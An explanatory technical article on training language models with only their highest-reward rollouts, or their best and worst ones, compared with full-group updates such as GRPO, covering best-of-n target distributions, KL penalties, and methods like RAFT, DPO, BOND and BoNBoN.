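# Training a language model only on its highest- and lowest-reward samples

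## What does it mean to train on only the best, or the best and worst, samples?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that answer, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over answers. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it π, with θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

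Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then usually on example answers that people have written or chosen. Reinforcement learning typically comes next. The model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so developers don't need to supply answers for it to copy.

In one training step, the training program samples several complete answers to a prompt, called rollouts. The rollouts for one prompt form a group. The program gives each rollout a score, called a reward, and uses the rewards to slightly adjust the model's parameters, θ. Group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the widely used method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sampled 64 answers per question, while *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) sampled four.

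The program doesn't have to use the whole group. A top-only update raises the probability of the highest-reward rollouts and ignores the rest. A best-and-worst update raises the probability of the highest-reward rollout and lowers the probability of the lowest-reward one. A full-group update weights every rollout by how far its reward is from the group's average.

### Proxy reward and true reward

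The score used in training is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality developers care about. For open-ended tasks such as conversation, the usual proxy is a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number for an answer. Developers fit it to human choices between pairs of answers, commonly under the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The fitted model matches human choices only roughly. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model that agreed with the human choice on 75.48% of validation pairs, so it ranked about one pair in four incorrectly.

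In mathematics and programming, a verifier can give a stricter score. This program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. It makes fewer mistakes than a reward model, but it is still a proxy, since a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty argument.

### One formula, different weights

A single expression covers all three updates. For a prompt x and rollouts y₁ to y_G, the program moves the parameters in the direction

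g = (1/G) · Σᵢ wᵢ ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | x)

The gradient ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which the log-probability of rollout yᵢ rises fastest, and wᵢ is the weight on that rollout. A positive weight pushes the rollout's probability up, and a negative weight pushes it down. A rollout with weight zero adds nothing to the update, but its probability may still change because all answers share the same parameters and their probabilities must sum to one.

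*DeepSeekMath* writes several training methods in this form and calls the weight a gradient coefficient. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives the coefficient for more methods, including ordinary pretraining, where every token has a weight of 1. *LaViDa-R1* (2026) extends the derivation to diffusion models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right.

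Suppose a reward model gives eight rollouts the rewards 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.229. The weights are then as follows.

| Reward | Top-only | Best-and-worst | Full group, reward minus mean | Full group, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 | −1.75 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.44 |
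| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.87 |
| 0.9 | +1 | +1 | +0.4 | +1.75 |

Ignoring signs, the full-group update already puts 57% of its total weight on the 0.1 and 0.9 rollouts, and none on the two rollouts at 0.5. Dropping the middle of this group would remove the other 43%, which is spread over four rollouts. The weights sum to 0 in every column except top-only, where they sum to 1. A top-only update therefore only trains the model to imitate one answer, and it treats the 0.1 and 0.7 rollouts alike.

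### The advantage

The full-group weight is called the advantage: a rollout's reward minus the group's mean, often divided by the group's standard deviation.

All eight rewards in the example are positive, so using them directly as weights would push up the probability of every rollout, including the 0.1 answer. Averaged over very many groups, the update would still be correct. The gradients of log-probability average to zero over the policy's own samples, so subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. The subtraction removes noise from each group's update. A variant called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each rollout with the mean of the others only, which gives the 0.9 answer an advantage of 0.457 instead of 0.4. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the two versions always differ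 by the same factor, G/(G − 1), which can be offset by changing the step size.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it removes the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all eight rewards by ten would not change the last column. With only two rollouts, it also removes the size of the gap between them. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that two standardized numbers always come out as +1 and −1, or as ±0.71 under the other common definition of the standard deviation. A pair with rewards 0.50 and 0.51 therefore gets the same weights as a pair with 0.1 and 0.9. A program that keeps the best and worst rollouts and then standardizes their rewards ends up with the best-and-worst column of the table.

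When a verifier scores each answer 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. If seven of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. In an evenly split group, every advantage is +1 or −1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes from a case like this that GRPO puts most emphasis on prompts where nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong, and very little on prompts where they are more evenly split. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect a difficulty bias and removes the division in a variant named Dr. GRPO.

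The emphasis is real but relative. Bay and Yearick prove that for rewards of 0 and 1, with k correct answers out of G, the GRPO update (before clipping and any penalty terms) is exactly

g = SD · (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with SD = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s̄₊ is the average gradient of the correct rollouts, s̄₋ is the average gradient of the wrong ones, and SD is the group's standard deviation. If these two averages differ by the same amount in both groups, the seven-to-one group produces a step of 0.33 and the evenly split group a step of 0.5. Without dividing by SD, the steps are 0.11 and 0.25. The division narrows the relative difference, but the evenly split prompt still moves the model more.

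A full-group update is zero when all answers in a group are right or all are wrong. Bay and Yearick calculate from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. A top-only update, by contrast, trains on all eight answers when all eight are correct.

### Old samples, fresh samples and distance from the start

Choosing which rollouts to keep is separate from choosing which model generates them. Offline sampling draws the answers once, from the model as it was before this training began, and trains on that fixed set. On-policy sampling draws new answers from the current policy as training proceeds. Many on-policy methods relax this slightly by taking several training steps on each batch. They multiply each answer's weight by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled, and they clip that ratio so that no update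 relies heavily on an answer whose probability has since changed a lot.

*DeepSeekMath* trained on correct answers only, using either a fixed set of samples or fresh samples from the current policy. The two versions performed about equally early on, but the one with fresh samples pulled ahead later, when the policy differed more from the model that generated the fixed set. Any comparison between an offline top-only method and an on-policy full-group method therefore mixes the effect of where the samples come from with the effect of which ones are kept. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates these by classifying methods by whether they sample from the current policy, whether they reuse those samples, and whether they push any answer's probability down.

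The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, which is the model before the training in question:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If only two answers are possible and training shifts their probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10, the divergence is 0.37. It becomes very large when the policy often gives answers that the reference policy would almost never give.

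Many methods maximize the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They include the penalty because a reward model learns from answers close to those of the original model and becomes unreliable further away. Liu and colleagues leave it out when a verifier supplies the reward, arguing that a rule-based check stays reliable as the answers change.

### The named methods

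Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is the simplest top-only method. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions to each problem in a school mathematics dataset. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or calculation and kept one for each distinct list of equations. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the 100 samples contained 53 correct solutions on average but only about five distinct ones. They added the solutions they kept to the original training examples and fine-tuned on the combined set.

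Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), from Dong and colleagues, needs only a ranking of the answers. It selects the highest-reward answer out of K (best-of-n selection), fine-tunes the model on the selected answers, and samples again from the improved model.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for fixed sets of human comparisons. Its loss for one pair is

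−log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

In the weighted formula, this gives the chosen answer a weight of +c and the rejected answer a weight of −c. The value of c starts at β/2, when the policy equals the reference policy, and shrinks towards zero as the policy comes to favour the chosen answer more strongly than the reference policy does. The fixed +1 and −1 in the example are a simplification that matters, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the varying weight can make the model degenerate.

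DPO can use preference pairs from any source. Xiong and colleagues list several projects that sample a group of answers and keep only the highest- and lowest-ranked to reduce noise in the comparisons. Running DPO on these pairs is the main way to apply the best-and-worst update in practice.

GRPO uses the standardized advantage with clipping and a KL penalty. RLOO and Dr. GRPO do not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal.

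| Method | Weights | Type of update | Usual source of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 1 on correct answers, 0 on others | Top-only | Offline |
| RAFT | 1 on the highest reward, 0 on others | Top-only | Current policy, in batches |
| DPO on best and worst | +c and −c, 0 on others | Best-and-worst | Offline, or in repeated rounds |
| GRPO, DAPO | Standardized advantage | Full group | Current policy |
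| RLOO, Dr. GRPO | Reward minus a mean | Full group | Current policy |

### Why discard samples

The original motive for training on selected samples was simplicity. After RAFT selects its answers, it trains on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which Dong and colleagues describe as more stable than reinforcement learning and easier to tune. Sampling, scoring and training can also run one after another, so only one model needs to be in memory at a time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time, typically held four: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic that estimates the expected reward. GRPO, a later algorithm, needs no critic, so RAFT's memory advantage over it is smaller. Rafailov and colleagues also sought simplicity with DPO, which replaces the reinforcement learning loop with a classification loss and needs no sampling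 during training. Discarding rollouts also reduces the computation per update, since the program computes gradients for fewer of them.

Some people also believe that a model learns the most from the extremes, and the Bradley–Terry model gives this some support. If the eight rewards in the example came from an accurate reward model, people would prefer the 0.9 answer to the 0.1 answer 69% of the time, but the 0.6 answer to a 0.5 answer only 52% of the time. A small error in the reward model is enough to reverse the second comparison.

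Some experimental evidence also favours training on both the best and worst samples over training on only the best. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) compared four ways of choosing a subset of each group of rollouts for GRPO training. Choosing the rollouts with the greatest variance in reward, which takes answers from both ends of the ranking, did better throughout training than choosing the highest rewards, a random subset or a spread of percentiles. The comparison covers only one experimental setting.

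## What distribution does training on the best sample aim at?

A top-only update trains the model to imitate the highest-reward sample in each group. If the model learned to do this perfectly, a single sample from it would have the same distribution as the best of n samples from the reference policy. That distribution has an exact formula, which shows how far top-only training would move the model and which answers it would make more likely.

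### The best-of-n distribution

For an answer y, let Q(y) be its quantile, the probability that a random answer from the reference policy scores no higher than y. An answer with Q = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the reference policy produces. To win, y has to come up in one of the n draws, and the other n − 1 answers must all score no higher, which happens with probability Q(y)^(n−1). If the same answer never comes up twice, this gives

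π_best(y) = n · π_ref(y) · Q(y)^(n−1)

Selection therefore multiplies each answer's probability by n · Q^(n−1), which is never more than n. With n = 8, the best answers become eight times as likely and a median answer becomes one-sixteenth as likely. Only answers above the 74th percentile gain probability, and an answer at the 70th percentile loses about a third of its probability.

The formula is exact when the scores are continuous. A language model chooses from discrete answers, though, and one answer can appear twice in a group. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, correct for this. Let Q₋(y) be the probability that a random answer scores strictly lower than y. They consider the position at which y first appears: every earlier draw must score strictly lower, and every later draw must score no higher. Adding up the n possible positions gives

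π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · Q(y)^(n−1) · Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ [Q₋(y) / Q(y)]^(i−1)

The sum takes the place of n. It is close to n when y is rare, since Q₋ and Q are then almost equal, and it equals 1 for the worst answer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) writes the same distribution as Q(y)^n − Q₋(y)^n. This is the chance that all n draws score no higher than y, minus the chance that they all score lower. Both versions assume that no two answers have the same reward, or that a fixed rule breaks ties.

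Suppose that only three answers are possible and n = 4.

| Answer | Reference probability | Q | Best-of-4 probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | ×0.125 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | ×1.16 |
| Best | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.59 | ×2.95 |

The correction matters a lot here. Without it, the three probabilities would come out as 0.25, 0.61 and 0.80, which add up to 1.66.

### How far the target is from the reference policy

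The KL divergence between the best-of-4 distribution and the reference policy in this example is 0.56. The usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.64. It comes from the continuous case, where the log of the multiplier is log n + (n − 1) log Q and the winner's log Q averages −1/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound when answers are discrete, and that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer.

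For an answer of several hundred tokens, δ is usually tiny and the formula is accurate, but it can be badly wrong for short answers. Beirami and colleagues show that with two equally likely answers, the divergence is at most log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100. A graph of reward against KL divergence that used the formula would then greatly overstate how far best-of-n moves from the original distribution.

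In the continuous case, n determines everything about the target's strength:

| n | Win rate against the reference policy | KL divergence | Quantile above which answers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 0.94 |

The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, and the average reward grows even more slowly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure) shows that the gain in average reward is at most a constant multiple of the square root of the KL divergence, if very high rewards are rare enough under the reference policy.

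### The equivalent KL penalty

Best-of-n selection looks quite different from maximizing expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, but the two can have the same solution. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

This holds because the objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π = π*. If the reward is log Q(y) and β is 1/(n − 1), the exponential becomes Q(y)^(n−1), and the solution is the best-of-n distribution. For discrete answers, Sessa and colleagues add a small term to the reward to account for repeated draws, but they left it out after finding that it made little difference in training.

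Top-only training on samples from a fixed reference policy therefore has a KL penalty built in, and n sets its strength. Choosing the best of eight corresponds to β = 1/7, and the best of 64 to β = 1/63.

The reward in this equivalent problem depends only on rank. In the group of eight from the previous section, raising the top reward from 0.9 to 50 would leave the best-of-n target unchanged, but that reward would dominate a full-group update that uses reward minus mean. Ignoring the size of the rewards protects training from a badly scaled reward model. It also discards information, because a winner that is barely better than the runner-up counts as much as one that is far better.

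The logarithm also makes the reward asymmetric. Moving from the median to the very top raises log Q by 0.69, while moving from the median to the bottom 1% lowers it by 3.9. Relative to median answers, the target distribution therefore penalizes bad answers much more strongly than it favors excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this asymmetry and the dependence on rank alone make the log-quantile reward harder to exploit than the raw output of a reward model.

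### Why best-of-n is close to optimal

The win rate is the probability that an answer from the new policy scores at least as well as one from the reference policy. It equals the average value of Q under the new policy, which is n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) asked which policy has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. This is the penalized problem again, with Q as the reward, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(c · Q(y)), where the allowed divergence determines c.

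Best-of-n uses log Q where the optimal policy uses Q, but the two functions have a similar shape near the top of the ranking, where most of the probability ends up. At the same divergence, the formulas give a win rate of 66.7% for best-of-2 and 67.6% for the optimal policy. Gui and colleagues find that this gap is largest at n = 2 and shrinks as n grows.

The theorem shows that best-of-n is optimal only in a limited sense. It concerns how often best-of-n wins, regardless of the margin, which Gui and colleagues consider inappropriate when rewards have a meaningful scale. It also defines a win using the same reward that picked the answers. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the method's effectiveness depends critically on the quality of that proxy reward. Finally, the theorem describes the target distribution, which a model trained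 on the winning answers may not reach.

### Training a model to match the target

The most direct way to learn the best-of-n distribution is to fine-tune on the winners, as RAFT does. This minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(π_best ‖ π), because the only part that depends on the model is the average log-probability it gives to winning answers, which supervised fine-tuning raises. The forward divergence is large when the model gives very little probability to answers that often win, so minimizing it encourages the model to cover all the winners. A model that cannot match the target exactly may then spread its probability too widely.

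When the samples come from the current policy, fine-tuning on winners also makes poor answers less likely on average, although it never trains on them. On average, it is equivalent to training on every rollout with weight n · Q^(n−1), where Q is now the quantile under the current policy. As with the group mean in the advantage, subtracting 1 from every weight leaves the average update unchanged. With n = 8, the resulting weights are +7 for the best possible answer, −0.94 for a median answer and −1 for the worst. Each update uses only one answer from the group, so it is a noisy estimate of this average.

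Fine-tuning on only the best samples has done poorly in practice. Gui and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, for dialogue and summarization. Training on the best answers alone improved only marginally on the reference policy. They call this approach data-inefficient, and their own method also uses the worst answer in its loss.

The alternative is to minimize the backward KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_best), which is large when the model often gives answers that rarely win. This encourages the model to concentrate on answers that are likely under the target, but it may stop giving some of them altogether. The gradient is an average over the model's own samples, and Sessa and colleagues show that it equals n − 1 times the ordinary policy gradient for the log-quantile reward with a penalty coefficient of 1/(n − 1). In their implementation, each sample's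 weight is its log quantile, minus the penalty term, minus the average for the other samples in the batch.

The choice of which rollouts to weight is separate from the choice of which distribution to aim at. The backward-KL method resembles a full-group update because it gives weight to every rollout, including negative weight to poor ones, but it aims at the same distribution as fine-tuning on winners alone.

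The backward method needs an estimate of Q for each answer. The simplest way to get one is to sample answers from the reference policy and count how many score no higher than the given answer.

#### BOND

BOND (best-of-n distillation) minimizes the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of the forward and backward divergences. Sessa and colleagues tested it on XSum, a dataset of news articles with short summaries. They started from a T5 model fine-tuned on the task and scored summaries with another T5 model. With n = 8, they compared the forward divergence alone, the backward divergence alone and an equal mixture of the two, using 16 samples per prompt to estimate the quantiles.

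The mixture kept both divergences low, whereas training on either one alone left the other higher. It also raised the summaries' average log quantile about as much as training on the backward divergence alone. Training on the forward divergence alone, which amounts to fine-tuning on winners, raised it less. Sessa and colleagues found the same pattern with n = 4 and n = 16. All the runs had the same target, so the difference comes from how the model was trained towards it.

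#### Variational best-of-n

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use the backward divergence alone and optimize it with PPO. They prove that their objective is never lower than

(n − 1) · E[log Q₋(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the average taken over the model's own answers. Apart from using the strict quantile Q₋, this is the log-quantile reward with its KL penalty again. Models trained on this simpler expression performed about as well as those trained on the full objective.

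The method lets n be chosen independently of the number of samples drawn. Amini and colleagues estimate the quantiles once, before training, and can then train toward the best-of-100 distribution without drawing 100 new answers at every step. In one test with n = 10, estimating the quantiles from 32 samples per prompt took ten minutes on a single GPU and gave results competitive with those from larger samples.

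Amini and colleagues first trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. They varied the strength of each method and looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL divergence. Half of these models came from variational best-of-n, whether reward was measured by its average or by win rate. They also tried fine-tuning on the best samples and found that it could not combine high reward with low divergence.

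In a second experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger reward model not used in training scored the summaries. With n = 100, variational best-of-n clearly beat standard PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, where the model mostly picks its most likely tokens, and the two were comparable at 0.75 and 1. Drawing 100 summaries and keeping the best one beat every trained model, so none fully reached the target.

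### Repeated rounds compound

When a method samples from the improved model after each round, as RAFT does, selection pressure builds up quickly. After one perfect round of best-of-n, an answer that was at quantile Q under the old policy is at Q^n under the new one. A second round raises this to the power n. M rounds of best-of-n are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-n^M from the original policy.

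The three-answer example confirms this. One round of best-of-2 changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. A second round gives 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, which is exactly the best-of-4 distribution. Ten rounds of best-of-2 use 20 samples per prompt but aim at the best of 1,024, and the KL divergence is about 5.9, compared with 0.19 for a single round. The equivalence is exact only if the model matches its target in every round, so real training will usually fall short of it. Still, the strength of the selection depends on the number of rounds as well as the group size. Five rounds of best-of-4, for example, also aim at the best of 1,024.

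Sessa and colleagues tested repetition in the same summarization setting. They ran BOND with n = 2 and n = 4, and every 1,000 training steps they replaced the anchor (the policy that supplies the samples) with the current policy. Single-target runs with n = 4, 8 and 16 levelled off, and those with smaller n did so sooner. The repeated runs kept improving and reached a given log quantile at about the same KL divergence as the single-target runs, so repeating selection with a small n gave nearly the same tradeoff with less compute.

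Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, samples only two answers from the anchor and one from the current policy for each prompt. It fine-tunes the policy on the better anchor answer. The policy's own answer gets a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and zero otherwise, however good it is. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected penalty is 0.69, the same as under the log-quantile reward. The anchor's parameters are a running average of the policy's. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than a standard policy-gradient method at four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models.

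#### Where repetition ends

Without regularization, repeated best-of-n moves all the probability to the highest-reward answers. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes this end point as the equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which each maximizes the average log-probability that its answer scores at least as well as its opponent's. The paper also analyses a version that mixes some of the reference policy back in after every round. With suitable mixing weights, this version converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, so it can leave some probability on lower-reward answers.

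Their algorithm, WIND (win rate dominance), uses the win rate itself as the game's payoff instead of its logarithm. They prove that the two games have nearly the same solution when the KL penalty is small. WIND needs only two samples per prompt in each round. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and compared WIND with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, a method that trains the model against itself.

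| After three rounds | WIND | J-BOND variant | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.18 | 76.12 | 74.91 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.31 | 77.36 | 80.86 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.20 | 7.78 | 7.91 |

The differences are small, and extra rounds did not always help. The J-BOND variant scored 76.12 on GSM8K after both its first and third rounds, while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.86 to 7.78. The compounding in the algebra applies to the training reward, and it did not appear in these benchmark scores.

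#### Softer selection

Selection by people is less strict than always taking the highest-reward sample. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study image generators that learn from pictures their users have picked. In their model, a user sees K candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, so the best candidate is the most likely choice but isn't always picked. They prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it rises quickly while rewards differ widely and stops rising when they are all equal. If the generator can represent any distribution, it converges to the original policy restricted to the highest-reward answers, in their original proportions.

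When K is very large, t rounds of this process match KL-penalized reward maximization with β = 1/t, so the strength of selection, 1/β, grows linearly with the number of rounds. Under strict best-of-n it grows exponentially, reaching n^M − 1 after M rounds. The first penalty applies to the raw reward and the second to the log quantile, so only the growth rates of 1/β are comparable.

Adding original data in every round keeps the distribution from concentrating completely. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up higher than in the original data, while the divergence stays bounded. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to preferences that vary from person to person, and finds the same limit when they don't vary.

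These results assume that preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets them drift towards whatever the model produces. Training only on selected outputs then has many possible end points, and any answer with a large enough initial lead can come to dominate. With enough reference data in every round, the process reaches the same end point from any start. A fixed reward model or verifier does not drift, but a reward model that developers keep refitting to ratings of recent outputs might.

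### When answers are only right or wrong

A verifier gives only two scores, so all correct answers tie for the highest. RFT, which filters out the wrong answers, aims at the reference policy conditioned on the answer being correct. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, this target distribution divides each correct answer's probability by p and sets each wrong answer's to zero. Correct answers keep their relative probabilities, so a common, clumsy solution stays more likely than a rare, elegant one.

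The KL divergence of this target is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the model solves the problem. It is 0.69 for a problem that the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one that it solves 1% of the time. A larger group is more likely to include a correct answer, but it does not change the target.

Best-of-n with random tie-breaking has a slightly different target, because it always returns a sample. If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.25 and n = 4, it returns a correct answer 68% of the time. In the other 32% of groups every answer is wrong, and a literal best-of-n method would train on one of them, while a filter would drop the group.

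*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) places both methods in one framework. It shows that training on the output of any accept-or-reject rule has the same target as KL-penalized reward maximization, where the reward is the log of an answer's chance of acceptance. A wrong answer has no chance of acceptance, so its reward is minus infinity. The result also covers keeping the top few answers. Keeping two out of eight can make an answer at most four times as likely, while keeping only the best can make it up to eight times as likely.

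Removing duplicates also changes the target. Anil and colleagues show that keeping one copy of each distinct correct answer gives a higher reward to answers with fewer copies in the group. Yuan and colleagues similarly kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, so their version of RFT gives rarer solutions more weight than simple conditioning would.

Once a model gives only correct answers to a problem, applying a right-or-wrong filter again removes nothing. Further rounds of training can still help if the model has not yet reached its target, or if training on some problems lets it solve others for the first time.

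## What does adding the worst sample change?

Adding the worst sample lowers a bad answer's probability directly, instead of letting it fall only as better answers become more likely. This often produces a better model from the same samples. The risk is that lowering one answer's probability does not determine which other answers become more likely.

### DPO sets a gap, not two levels

With r̂(y) short for β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], the loss of DPO, the usual best-and-worst method, is

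L = −log σ( r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) )

and its gradient is

∇θ L = −β · σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) · [ ∇θ log π(chosen) − ∇θ log π(rejected) ]

DPO gives the chosen answer the weight c = β · σ(…) and the rejected answer the weight −c. The size of c shrinks slowly. With β = 0.1, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to grow by 22 before the σ factor falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

The loss depends only on how much the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities has grown. Suppose β = 0.1. If the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 9, the gap grows by 10 and the loss is 0.31. The loss is also 0.31 if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 20 and the rejected answer's falls by 30, although the chosen answer is then almost 500 million times less likely than before.

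When a fixed reward model ranks the pairs, the loss also has no minimum at any finite gap, because the model always ranks the same two answers in the same order and a wider gap always lowers the loss. People who label pairs sometimes disagree, and their disagreements raise the loss when the gap gets very wide. In practice, the shrinking σ factor and the limited length of training keep the gap finite.

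### When a downward push helps

In 2024, developers still disagreed about whether they needed reinforcement learning or contrastive methods such as DPO, or whether imitating good answers was enough. Tajwar and colleagues tested this partly by adding a downward push, which they call a negative gradient, to best-of-n training. They sampled ten answers and used the loss

L = −log π(y_best) + β · Σ_{j ≠ best} log π(y_j)

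Here β is the weight on the second term, usually 1. The loss pushes down all nine other answers, including the runner-up, whereas a best-and-worst update pushes down only the worst. The loss also has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Its downward push never weakens as the gap grows, unlike DPO's. Tajwar and colleagues found that training could quickly become unstable, so they stopped pushing an answer down once its probability fell below a threshold.

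They tried this loss on a toy problem with ten-token answers and a model of 0.9 million parameters. In one version, the reference policy rarely gave the best answers, and in the other, the best answers were close to its usual ones. Adding the worst sample clearly improved on plain best-of-n in both versions and brought the results close to those of IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss.

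In experiments with language models, DPO did much better than fine-tuning on only the preferred answers when the reward favoured answers far shorter than the model's usual ones. The two methods performed about equally when the reward favoured answers of average length. DPO also achieved higher rewards on two general instruction-following datasets, with models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters.

Tajwar and colleagues concluded that negative gradients help most when good answers are rare under the reference policy. This supports using the worst sample on prompts that the model usually answers badly, but gives less reason to use it where the model already does well. Tajwar and colleagues also found that fresh samples bring a separate benefit. In the tasks that rewarded unusually short answers, DPO on pairs from the current policy beat both DPO on fixed pairs and PPO, which uses fresh samples but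 a different loss.

### BoNBoN: a finite gap and an anchor

Gui and colleagues address both weaknesses of the DPO loss. Their method, BoNBoN, trains on the best and worst of n samples. Its loss sets a finite target for the gap between the two and adds a term that keeps the best answer likely.

The target comes from the best-of-n distribution, which changes the log-probability of an answer at quantile Q by log n + (n − 1) log Q. The average of log Q is −1/n for the best of n samples, as before, and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. Subtracting one average change from the other gives the target gap:

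gap = (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

| n | Average change for the best answer | Average change for the worst answer | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.19 | −0.81 | 1.0 |
| 4 | +0.64 | −4.86 | 5.5 |
| 8 | +1.20 | −16.95 | 18.2 |
| 16 | +1.84 | −47.94 | 49.8 |

With n = 8, about 93% of the gap should come from making the worst answer less likely. The best answer should gain only a little, so a modest error in the wrong direction is enough to make it lose probability.

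The contrastive part of the loss is the squared difference between the actual growth of the gap and this target. Gui and colleagues found that training on this part alone could lower the probability of both answers, as long as the worst fell further. In their experiments the probability tended to move to very long answers. The full loss therefore adds ordinary fine-tuning on the best answer:

L = α · [−log π(best)] + (1 − α) · (growth of the gap − target gap)²

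They set α to 0.005 so that the two terms contribute about equally to the total. The squared term targets the best-of-n distribution only on average, although they present both terms as targeting it. With n = 8, a pair at quantiles 0.9 and 0.1 has a gap of 15.4 under that distribution, and a pair at 0.95 and 0.01 has a gap of 31.9, but the loss pulls both towards the average gap of 18.2.

In their dialogue and summarization experiments, Gui and colleagues compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO, each at several penalty strengths. They trained both baselines on the same best-and-worst pairs and, in separate runs, on the datasets' original pairs. The same reward model ranked the samples and scored the results, so the experiments do not test training on a flawed reward.

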